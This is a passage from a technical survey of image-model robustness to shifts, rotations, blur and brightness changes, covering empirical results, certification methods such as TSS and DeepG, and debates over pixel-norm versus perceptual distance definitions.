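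Training on all 24 transformations, with one chosen at random for each image, raised the average to 50.0% and accuracy on unaltered images to 71.8%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues also found that training on one random transformation per image worked about as well as worst-of-10 training and took a sixth of the computation. This appears to conflict with the small benefit that Engstrom and colleagues found from augmentation on ImageNet. The results probably differ in part because Sehwag and colleagues used networks trained with no augmentation as their baseline, which leaves more room for improvement, and because 50 random draws are a weaker test than a grid of 775.

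Training against one transformation improved robustness to others in its group but hardly at all to those in other groups, so a defender can't expect training on rotations to help with fog. On ImageNet, accuracy against other transformations in the same group rose by 6 to 20 points. Across groups, the average change was slightly negative, and training against blur lowered accuracy under photometric attacks by 6 points.

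### One-pixel shifts on newer networks

Moving a crop window within a larger image imitates a slight turn of the camera and needs no interpolation or invented border pixels. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resized each image to 256 × 256 pixels, cut out a 224 × 224 window, and moved the window by a few pixels. This removes a strip of the scene at one edge and adds a new strip at the opposite edge.

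Robustness to image shifts can be measured with two scores. Consistency, a form of probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a random shift leaves the prediction unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every allowed shift. Both scores compare the prediction on the shifted image with the prediction on the original image, not with the true label.

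| Model | Random 1-pixel shift | Worst 1-pixel shift | Worst 9-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 87.7% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on very large image collections but were still sensitive to small shifts in an image's position. Some researchers had hoped that training on so much data would prevent this. Shifting an image by a single pixel could change DINOv2's label on about one image in fifteen, and OpenCLIP did slightly worse than the much older ResNet-50.

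More alarmingly, Shifman and Weiss also report that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the network's internal description of around 40% of images. To measure this, they used the description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether the shift changed the result. This test is very strict, because several pictures of, say, golf balls may be almost equally similar to the original, and a tiny change can then reorder them.

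AFC is a convolutional network that is, by construction, fully invariant to the group of cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. But a real camera movement brings in new content, and the worst one-pixel window shift still changed AFC's label on 2.7% of images.

Shifman and Weiss propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible smaller window in the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring window. If the image shifts by a pixel, the same window usually scores highest again, so the network receives the same pixels. The rule doesn't need to locate the object, and even a random filter works. For DINOv2, this raised the share of labels that stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift from 93.5% to almost 99%, and reduced accuracy from 84.1% to about 82.5%. ConvNeXt-L lost more accuracy, around five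 points.

### Building the invariance in

Networks are sensitive to one-pixel shifts partly because they shrink the image as they process it. Suppose a layer keeps every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The layer outputs 0, 0, 0. After a shift of one pixel, it outputs 1, 1, 1, although the pattern is the same. This effect is called aliasing. Averaging neighbouring values before discarding any gives 0.5 everywhere in both cases.

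*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applies this kind of smoothing throughout a vision transformer and replaces its attention layers with a version whose output shifts with the image. In a worst-case search over a grid of cyclic shifts, ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for the ordinary network, XCiT-Small, but only from 81.8% to 81.3% for the modified one. An alternative design that guarantees invariance to whole-pixel shifts also kept 81.3%. When the grid included half-pixel shifts, that design dropped to 78.2%, while the modified network kept 81.1%. The modified network takes more computation, and these figures are for cyclic shifts, which are easier to handle than real ones.

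A similar approach helps with rotation. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) compares an ordinary network, VMamba, with an equivariant version, whose internal features turn with the image. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, training VMamba on rotations through the full circle lowered its accuracy on upright images from 88.0% to 86.5%, and its accuracy still varied between 85.0% and 86.5% across the four right-angle rotations. The equivariant version stayed between 88.4% and 88.6%.

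Standard classifiers still lose accuracy on ordinary rotations. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) rotated ImageNet photographs by 15°, 30° and 45° in each direction. Average accuracy fell from 80.3% to 67.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 83.8% to 75.4% for the newer ConvNeXt-B. These figures average over six fixed angles, so accuracy at the worst angle for each image would be lower. Their training method, which encourages a network to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation, improved average accuracy on transformed images by about half a percentage point or less.

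### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested several with cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of 30° either way, and other mild changes. In one example, a two-pixel shift changed whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, said that a picture contained two monarch butterflies.

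Larger models also changed their answers. GPT-4o did so for 15% of images under at least one of the two rotations and for 19% under at least one shift. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 16% and 17%. Each individual transformation changed only 7–8% of answers. Both models are now several generations old, so current models may have lower rates.

Some of those changes could be correct, because the answer to a question like "Is the squirrel climbing up?" may depend on which way up the picture is. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separated questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and repeated the test with rotations through the full 360 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, as they should, but a considerable number of answers to the other questions also changed.

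In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images in two question-answering benchmarks and tested 11 open models. How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On the more visual benchmark, severely reducing brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass-like blur that displaces nearby pixels lowered it by 8.1 and turning the image upside down lowered it by 10.3. The most damaging changes, such as strong resampling, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that these models are vulnerable because they cut the image into small patches, and spatial changes scramble what is inside each patch.

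These tests are milder than the grid attacks on classifiers because each setting produces one altered version of an image, with no search for the most harmful version. But the benchmark keeps the original answer key when it flips an image, so some recorded errors may be correct answers to questions about left and right or up and down.

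## Proofs of robustness to transformations

Testing a grid of angles proves robustness at the angles in between only if the evaluator also has a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast some quantity can change with the angle. One such quantity is the network's margin, the correct label's score minus the highest other score. If the margin is 0.2 at both 4° and 6° and can change by at most 0.15 per degree, it must be at least 0.05 everywhere between them, since no angle there is more than 1° from a tested one. For a deep network, a bound on the margin itself is usually too loose to help, so most methods for rotation bound how fast the image changes with the angle.

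Testing every setting of a transformation proves robustness only when there are finitely many settings. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) notes that enumeration can certify robustness to whole-pixel shifts because there are finitely many of them. Enumeration doesn't work for rotations because angles are continuous and can't all be tested.

Certifying a distance ball big enough to hold every rotated copy of an image would also prove robustness to rotation. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, object that such a ball contains far more than the rotated images, so the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything. The same problem arises with shifts. Suppose a digit 1 is drawn as a white vertical stroke on black, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, an ℓ2 distance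 of √40, or about 6.3. Erasing it changes 20 pixels, a distance of about 4.5. Any ℓ2 ball centered on the original image that contains the shifted 1 therefore also contains a blank image. In the ℓ∞ norm, the shift has size 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

### Random parameters instead of random pixels

TSS stands for transformation-specific smoothing. Ordinary randomized smoothing takes a vote over copies of an image with random pixel noise. For transformations such as brightness, TSS randomizes the transformation's parameter instead:

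1. Draw many random parameter values and apply the transformation to the image with each one.
2. Classify all the copies and return the most common label.
3. From the vote counts, calculate a lower bound p_A on the true share of the winning label and an upper bound p_B on the share of the runner-up.
4. Convert the gap between p_A and p_B into a range of parameters that can't change the result.

For brightness, the transformation adds the same number b to every pixel. TSS draws b from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Suppose someone brightens the image by 0.2 before the classifier receives it. The classifier then adds its own random b, so each copy is brighter than the original by b + 0.2. The distribution of brightness settings has moved by 0.2 and kept its shape, just as a pixel change moves the cloud of noisy images in ordinary smoothing. The same worst-case argument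 applies, but along a single line of brightness values. The prediction stays the same for every b smaller in size than

R = (τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If τ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −1.28, so R is about 0.51. After a brightening of 0.2, at least 78% of the copies would still get the winning label. Certifying every change up to 0.4 requires about 84% of the original copies to get the winning label.

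Adding 0.51 to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 change of about 28. Pixel noise with σ = 0.5 and a winning share of 99% certified a radius of only 1.16. The brightness certificate allows a much larger change because it covers only shifts that add the same amount to every value, so it doesn't apply if someone brightens only the left half of the picture.

The calculation also ignores clipping. Ordinary image files can't store values above 1, so brightening a pixel of 0.8 by 0.4 gives 1, and darkening it again by 0.4 gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues certify the unclipped version, in which the two changes cancel exactly.

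### Resolvable transformations

The brightness proof works because two brightness changes in a row equal one change with a different setting. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if it has this property, that is, if for any settings α and β there is a setting γ with

ψ_β(ψ_α(x)) = ψ_γ(x).

The setting γ may depend on α and β but not on the image. For a fixed α, different values of β must give different values of γ, and γ must vary smoothly with β.

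Brightness is the simplest case, since changing it by α and then β equals one change of γ = α + β. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours using bell-shaped weights, and its settings also add if each is the square of the blur radius. Blurring with radius 2 and then radius 3 therefore equals one blur with radius √13, or about 3.6. Blur settings are never negative, so TSS can draw them from an exponential distribution, and this gave a larger average certified range than the alternatives Li and colleagues tried.

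A combined change of contrast and brightness is resolvable too, though the settings don't simply add. Let the transformation turn x into e^k(x + b). Applying it with (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂),

which has the same form. The certificate needs an extra step here, because the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, certify resolvable transformations and their combinations by a related route, which bounds how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change with the parameters.

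### Why rotation needs another method

Rotation would be resolvable on an idealised image, but it isn't on a pixel grid, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels. Half-pixel shifts are a simpler example of the same problem. Shifting the row 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right averages each value with its left-hand neighbour and gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, whereas a single shift by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 1, 0. No single shift of any size reproduces the twice-averaged row. Similarly, two rotations by 15° give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30°, and the difference is called interpolation error.

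For rotation and scaling, TSS therefore goes back to pixel noise. The image rotated by 10.01° equals the image rotated by 10° plus some small difference in pixel values. Adding a pixel difference is a resolvable operation, and Li and colleagues call a transformation differentially resolvable if a resolvable one can bridge the gap between any two of its settings in this way. The proof covers the curve of rotated images with many small ℓ2 balls instead of one huge one:

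1. Choose evenly spaced angles across the range and rotate the image to each.
2. At each angle, use ordinary smoothing to find an ℓ2 radius within which the prediction holds. Call the smallest of these radii R.
3. Find a number M such that every rotated image, at any angle in the range, is within ℓ2 distance M of one of the chosen images.
4. If all the chosen images get the same label and M is less than R, the balls cover the whole curve and the prediction holds at every angle.

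The hard part is bounding M, because it depends on infinitely many angles. TSS samples more angles between each pair of neighbouring chosen angles and measures the squared distance from the image at each sampled angle to the images at the chosen angles. A Lipschitz bound then limits how much larger the squared distance can be at angles between the samples. For example, suppose the squared distance is 0.010 at one sampled angle and 0.012 at another 0.001° away, and it can change by at most 10 per degree. Between these angles, it can exceed the average of the two values, 0.011, by at most half of 10 × 0.001, which is 0.005. The squared distance is therefore at most 0.016, and the distance is at most about 0.13.

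Li and colleagues derive the Lipschitz bound from the image. A pixel's brightness can change quickly during rotation if its surroundings have strong contrast or if it is far from the centre, where each degree moves the content further. At 100 pixels from the centre, one degree moves the content by about 1.7 pixels.

This two-level scheme, a form of stratified sampling, saves much computation because the finer angles need only image comparisons. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 chosen angles and 200 finer ones in each gap. The smoothed classifier, which may need up to 10,000 noisy copies per angle, therefore ran at 556 angles instead of about 111,000. M doesn't depend on the network, so an evaluator can compute it once per image and reuse it.

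The TSS certificate covers a slightly altered form of rotation. Pixel values near the corners can change abruptly as parts of the image enter or leave the frame, so TSS sets every pixel outside the largest centred circle to black. This removes about 21% of a square image.

### Results on ImageNet

TSS was the first method to certify a substantial share of standard ImageNet photographs against the worst setting of such transformations. The table gives results on 500 test images, and each proof has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% of unaltered images correctly.

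| Transformation | TSS, unaltered images | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

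The brightness result is excellent, with a proof for nearly every image that the network classifies correctly. The rotation result is much less impressive. The smoothed network has a certified accuracy of 30.4%, but it loses 28 points of accuracy on unaltered images and does about as well under attack as the ordinary network. For scaling, it does clearly worse than the ordinary network. However, the ordinary network's scores come from attacks and are only upper bounds on its robustness, while 30.4% is a lower bound.

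Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the pixel noise. With σ = 0.25, accuracy on unaltered images was 55.6%, but certified accuracy against rotation was only 9.8% because the balls were too small. Raising σ to 1 increased certified accuracy to 20.0% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 32.2%. Certifying each ImageNet image took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

An earlier paper on smoothing, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), reported robustness to ±30° rotations for half the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, an easier version of the dataset. Li and colleagues report that its method certified 16% of inputs on the full dataset, and only against angles drawn at random from a fixed distribution. This is probabilistic robustness, whereas the 30.4% holds against an attacker who picks the angle.

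*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) reached 39% on ImageNet at ±10°, where it lists TSS at 33%. The method draws random angles between −λ and λ and certifies every rotation smaller than λ(p_A − p_B), which is 18° when λ = 36°, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2. The formula is simple because the attacker can change only the angle, which is added to the classifier's random angle before a single interpolation. In practice, a system usually receives an image that is already rotated, and any rotation it applies afterwards interpolates the pixels again. Alfarra and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of TSS, so the six-point gain is weak evidence of progress on the original problem.

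### Deterministic bounds

DeepG, published in 2019, proves robustness to rotation with no random sampling of predictions and no chance of error. For each pixel, it looks for two straight lines, one that stays below the pixel's brightness and one that stays above it as the angle varies (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026, *Certified geometric robustness*).

Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.2 when the image is rotated by 0°, 0.5 at 1° and 0.6 at 2°. The line 0.2 + 0.2θ is at or below the brightness at all three angles, but it may be above the brightness at angles in between. DeepG therefore divides the range of angles into short intervals and calculates the brightness minus the line at the middle of each. If this gap is 0.01 at the middle of an interval 0.1° wide and can change by at most 0.4 per degree, the brightness can fall at most 0.01 below the line in that interval. Lowering the line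 by the largest such amount across all intervals makes it a valid lower bound at every angle. Bound propagation then carries the lines for all pixels through the network to check that the correct label always scores highest.

The slopes matter because they tie all the pixels to the same angle. A cruder method gives each pixel a fixed range and lets the pixels vary independently. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, fixed ranges certified 20.2% of images and DeepG certified 62.5%. Splitting the angles into smaller pieces and proving robustness on each piece separately also raises the share of images certified. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of MNIST images at ±30° with pieces 6° wide, and 98% with pieces 1° wide.

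*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) notes that DeepG's lines approach the best possible ones as it takes more samples and extends the method to three-dimensional point clouds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each line with several connected segments, which fit the curve more closely but need a slower solver.

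The main improvement since then has been speed. In Super-DeepG, Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. With the same certified accuracy, Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds per MNIST image at ±30°, compared with 211 for DeepG, and 7.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at ±10°, compared with 2,390. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images at ±5° on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for a network with no special training for rotation.

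Published figures for these methods are not always comparable. For DeepG on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, Alfarra and colleagues list 87.8%, but Li and colleagues give 62.5% and Cohen and colleagues 65%. The 87.8% is probably a share of the images that the network labelled correctly before any alteration, while the others are shares of all images. Cohen and colleagues' network labelled 74% of unaltered images correctly, and 65 is 87.8% of 74.

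Smoothing works better than deterministic methods for wide ranges of transformations, as it does for large networks. For rotations of up to ±30° on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of images with TSS and 10.6% with DeepG. A manufacturer that has to certify a small fixed network may still prefer a deterministic proof. Aircraft companies contributed to both Super-DeepG and the work of Durand and colleagues.

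Durand and colleagues extend the segment method from flat rotations to camera movements. Their formulas describe how a flat object, such as a road sign or runway, changes shape in the picture when the camera turns or moves. The formulas require that the lens is known and that no other object blocks the view as the camera moves. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula is valid even when the scene isn't flat.

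### Transformations without a formula

Nobody can write a short formula for snow on a road or for a dumpling that becomes more triangular. To certify robustness to such changes, researchers use a learned model of the change instead. The proof then covers the model's version of snow, and it applies to real snow only to the extent that the two match.

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a surrogate network that takes an image and a strength setting and imitates the transformation. It adds random noise to the strength setting and to an inner layer of the surrogate, which makes the imitated transformation resolvable in a larger space. If the surrogate's output is always within ℓ2 distance ε of the real transformed image, the certified range for the real transformation is at least R(1 − Aε), where R is the certified range for the surrogate and A is a constant that doesn't depend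 on the classifier. For example, if R = 0.5 and Aε = 0.1, the certified range for the real transformation is at least 0.45.

On CIFAR-10, GSmooth certified 45.3% of images against pixelation and 25.0% against defocus blur, two transformations that TSS can't handle. For rotation at ±10° it certified 65.6%, five percentage points less than TSS. The correction for ε is valuable, but ε has to bound the surrogate's error at every transformation strength in the certified range, so a low average error on test images isn't enough.

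Other methods use a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Moving the code along a line might gradually add a smile to a face. ApproxLine (2021) and GCERT (2023) certify a classifier's robustness to such changes. Their guarantees don't cover real faces that the generator can't produce. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) object in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* that training the generator takes a lot of data for each kind of change.

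Yang and colleagues instead use text prompts with CLIP, a model that converts images and phrases into vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. CLIP labels an image by finding the label text whose embedding is most similar to the image's. To describe a change of shape, the user writes two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", whose embeddings define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's embedding that lies in this plane by an angle φ towards the second prompt's embedding, and leaves the part at right angles to the plane unchanged.

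Along this path, the margin between any two labels has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, with A, B and C known. Setting the margin to zero and solving for φ gives the exact points where the label can change. For example, if the margin is 0.1 cos φ − 0.1 sin φ, the label holds until φ = 45°. For one photograph of gyoza, the prediction stayed the same for the first 77% of the path to "triangular" and then changed to samosa.

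This proof relies on two assumptions and does not involve running the image encoder on a changed photograph. The first is that similarity to a prompt measures how triangular the food is. The second is that a real photograph of more triangular gyoza would have an embedding on the calculated path. Yang and colleagues relax the second assumption by allowing the real embedding to lie up to a distance δ from the path. The margin must then exceed δ times the distance between the two label embeddings. If δ = 0.1 and the label embeddings are 0.5 apart, the safe range in the example shrinks from 45° to about 24°. The user has to choose δ, which Yang and colleagues did not estimate from real images.

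They compared the calculated paths with paths fitted to sequences of images, measuring the share of each path on which the label stayed the same. On AI-generated sequences, the average difference in this share was below 10 percentage points for every attribute. On real photographs, it was 3 points for the backgrounds of cars, but 21 for the colour of textures and 27 for the viewpoint of aircraft. With errors that large, the certificate is better suited to exploring a model's weak points than to guaranteeing its behaviour.

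*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses training examples instead of formulas or prompts. For each input, it finds the 500 most similar training examples and works out the directions in which they vary. It then adds random noise only in those directions, with more noise where the examples differ more. The certified region is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball). If the noise scale σ is 0.5 and all 100 noisy copies get the same prediction, the region extends 0.75 of the examples' standard deviation in each direction. That is a distance of 3 where the standard deviation is 4, and 0.15 where it is 0.2.

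In a test on 100 photographs of faces, a smile detector had a certified accuracy of 92% with shaped noise at σ = 0.5, against 45% with ordinary smoothing. However, the same σ gives very different amounts of noise in the two methods. In one example from a test on a network's internal concepts, ordinary noise moved the input a distance of 90, while shaped noise moved it about 5. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and report that restricting the directions of the noise still helps when the amounts of noise are equal.

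The guarantee covers less than the idea of natural variation suggests. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 of the many thousands of directions in which a photograph can vary, so a new picture of the same face will almost certainly lie outside it. The proof also applies only when the noise keeps the shape calculated for the original image. A system that received an altered image would find new neighbours and use different noise, so the certificate doesn't cover its prediction.

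## What each definition covers and what it leaves out

If a 28 × 28 black image has a white vertical line, one pixel wide, running from top to bottom, then moving the line one pixel to the right turns 28 white pixels black and 28 black pixels white. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √56, or about 7.5. If the line instead stays in place and noise changes every pixel by 0.3, brightening the black ones and darkening the white ones, the ℓ2 distance is larger, √(784 × 0.3²) = 8.4, but the ℓ∞ distance is only 0.3.

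The two perturbation sets overlap slightly, but neither contains the other. The ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, includes the noisy image, which no sideways shift can produce because shifting can't turn a black background grey. The moved line is a sideways shift, but it falls outside the ball. Very small shifts are in both sets. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of 0.3 pixels dims the line to 0.7 and brightens the column next to it to 0.3, which is just inside the ball. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the line could move by only about a thirtieth of a pixel.

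As with the shifted digit 1, an ℓ2 ball large enough to include the moved line also includes very different pictures. Replacing the vertical line with a horizontal one changes 54 pixels, a distance of about 7.3, so the horizontal line is closer to the original than the vertical line moved by one pixel. Moving the vertical line ten pixels gives the same distance as moving it one.

An attacker could also move the line and then add the noise. The result is 0.7 from the original in ℓ∞ distance and isn't a shifted copy of it, so it belongs to neither set. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) define a larger set that includes such images by taking an ℓ∞ ball around every allowed rotation and shift of the original. They point out that people can't tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with a little noise added.

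### Distances measured on photographs

Photographs are smoother than a white line on black, so a small shift could change their pixels much less. Away from the borders, a one-pixel shift stays within 8/255 only if no pixel differs from its neighbour in that direction by more than eight brightness levels, so a single sharp edge can be enough to exceed the limit.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, report the distances between the original and transformed versions of two 32 × 32 photographs from Engstrom and colleagues. After a slight rotation and shift, a network labelled the photograph of a dog as a cat and the photograph of a horse as a truck. The table gives the smaller of the two distances in each norm.

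| Norm | Distance from the original, at least | Largest possible | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (colour values changed) | 3,010 | 3,072 | no single standard |
| ℓ2 | 15.83 | 55.43 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.87 | 1 | 0.031 |

The ℓ2 distance is over 30 times the usual budget, the same distance as changing every colour value by about 0.29. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, which gives broader evidence than two pictures that fooled a network and could be unusual. They measured the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, and none of the altered images fell within the standard limits. Very small transformations would, as the line shows, but a claim about a pixel ball covers essentially none of the transformations of the size that researchers usually test.

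### Rewriting one definition as the other

Mathematically, either definition is easy to turn into the other. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) write a changed image as G(x, δ), where x is the original image, G is a rule for altering it and δ is the rule's setting. If G rotates the image, δ is an angle. If G(x, δ) = x + δ, then δ is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, and limiting its norm to ε gives the ordinary distance ball. Adding noise is therefore also a transformation, but it has 784 parameters for a 28 × 28 image, while rotation has one.

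Conversely, we can express robustness to rotation using a distance. Define the distance from x to x′ as the smallest angle, in degrees, by which we must rotate x to get x′, or infinity if no rotation works. The ball of radius 30 around x then contains exactly the rotations of x by up to 30° in either direction. This distance isn't symmetric, because interpolation means x′ can be 10 from x while x is infinitely far from x′. But the formal definition of robustness only needs a perturbation set, and the ball is one.

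Schuchardt and colleagues work through the reduction in an appendix and distinguish three cases:

- **The transformations form a group.** An example is the four quarter turns. Schuchardt and colleagues' own definition of robustness allows a small change within a distance budget followed by any transformation in the group. With a budget of zero, only the transformations remain, and if the correct answer is the same after all of them, this is transformation-specific robustness.
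- **The allowed transformations are only part of a group.** An example is cyclic shifts of at most three pixels. The formula is the same, but the maximum runs over fewer transformations, so the requirement is weaker.
- **There is no group, or the pixels don't follow its rules.** Here they choose any distance whose ball is exactly the set of transformed images, as in the angle example. Transformation-specific robustness then becomes ordinary robustness within a distance ball.

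Most transformations in image tests belong to the last case, because they involve interpolation, lose content at the borders or have no exact inverse. Schuchardt and colleagues equate the first case with the transformations that Li and colleagues call resolvable, which isn't quite right. Gaussian blur is resolvable, but blurs don't form a group, because blurring an image again can't undo an earlier blur.

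### What survives the rewriting

The perturbation sets that researchers use for the two definitions differ, however they are written. But if any set can be written in either form, the words "distance" and "transformation" don't by themselves indicate a deep difference.

The two definitions differ in the number of free parameters, which determines how thoroughly an evaluator can search the set of allowed images. Writing noise as a transformation, G(x, δ) = x + δ, still leaves 784 free parameters for a 28×28 image, one per pixel. The definitions also differ in how much work it takes to check whether an image is in the set. Subtracting the original image is enough for a ball defined by pixel distance, but for a ball defined by rotation angle, we have to search for a rotation that produces the image.

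The two definitions also rely on different reasons for believing that the true label stays the same. For a pixel ball, the reason is that every pixel value has changed only slightly. For rotations, the reason is that people know how rotation affects an object's identity. Rotating a dog doesn't change what it is, though rotating a digit can. Describing the rotations as a ball doesn't add a new reason or change which rotations alter the label.

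Finally, a distance built from a list of transformations doesn't measure how large a change outside the list is. If an image is rotated by ten degrees and one pixel is then brightened by one level, the result will normally be at infinite distance from the original, although nobody could see the extra change. A useful distance would have to be defined without the list and still put both the moved line and faint noise close to the original. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) describes a similar ideal, an image distance that doesn't change under affine transformations such as rotation and scaling, or at least stays near zero for small shifts.

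### Pixel norms and human judgement

Sharif and colleagues distinguish two requirements for such a distance. Closeness should be necessary for similarity, meaning that every similar-looking image lies in the ball. It should also be sufficient, meaning that every image in the ball looks similar. The rotated dog and horse look similar to the originals but are far from them in pixel norms, so closeness in those norms isn't necessary for similarity.

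To test whether closeness in the norm is sufficient for images to look similar to people, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small images. Some people saw the originals, others saw attacks designed to fool only a network, and others saw changes of similar size designed to mislead people as well. When the last kind of change altered about 4% of the pixels in a digit, roughly 31 of 784, people gave the original label only 3% of the time. Sharif and colleagues conclude that the norm permits such changes. They don't conclude that published attacks look different from the originals, since most attack methods don't try to mislead people.

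A different norm might do better. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the whole family of p-norms at once in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* The p-norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the pixel changes, each raised to the power p. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened an alteration step by step until they could just notice it. The study had data from 42 people after excluding anyone who failed an attention check.

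The test works without assuming a value for p. Suppose two alterations each change 288 colour values by the same amount a. Both have size a × 288^(1/p) in every p-norm, so if people judged changes by any p-norm, they would start to notice both at the same a. In the cat picture, people noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 brightness levels, but noticed the same kind of change around the eyes at 37. In the panda picture, a change to the whole picture was harder to see than a change to only a central square (9.5 levels against 6), although at any given level the whole-picture change is at least as large in every p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

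Three alternatives also failed: earth mover's distance (how much brightness must move to turn one image's histogram into the other's), SSIM (a standard image-quality score), and the distance between the two images' features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. The feature distance did particularly poorly. On the macaw, a just-noticeable change to scattered red values had a median feature distance of 1.8, while a just-noticeable change made by PGD had one of 13.6. The 3-norm, which is rarely used, fit best, but even that varied a lot between alterations.

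This is good evidence against pixel norms as a model of what people notice, even though the study used only three photographs. It doesn't show how far an image can be rotated before people notice, because the study included no rotations and participants were told so. People can also notice a change to an image without changing their minds about its label.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, uses this distinction to argue for dropping the limit ε. Under the broader definition, x′ is an adversarial example if it has the same true label as the original and the model classifies the original correctly but x′ incorrectly, even if people can see the change. This covers rotation, blur and noise. Borji suggests plotting accuracy against the strength of each change instead of testing one strength. The definition assumes that someone can supply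 the true label of every x′, which evaluators can avoid by using a distance limit.

### Learned perceptual distances

A distance can also come from a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS to define the perturbation set. LPIPS runs both images through a convolutional network and collects the outputs of its units at several layers. It scales the outputs at each position to length one, divides by a factor for the size of the layer, and puts everything into one long list φ(x). The distance is the ordinary ℓ2 distance between the lists:

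d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The perturbation set contains every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, so it is an ℓ2 ball among network features instead of pixels. Searching it is harder than searching a pixel ball, because there is no simple formula for projecting an image back into it. The stronger of their two attacks therefore maximizes

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where L grows as the classifier moves towards a mistake. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with distance outside it, and the attack adjusts λ to find a mistake within the budget.

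Laidlaw and colleagues asked people to judge seven kinds of attack at several strengths and found that LPIPS correlated well with how noticeable the changes were. Deep features failed in Sen and colleagues' study, but the two results may not conflict, because that study used only one layer near the end of the network, while LPIPS combines many layers and rescales them.

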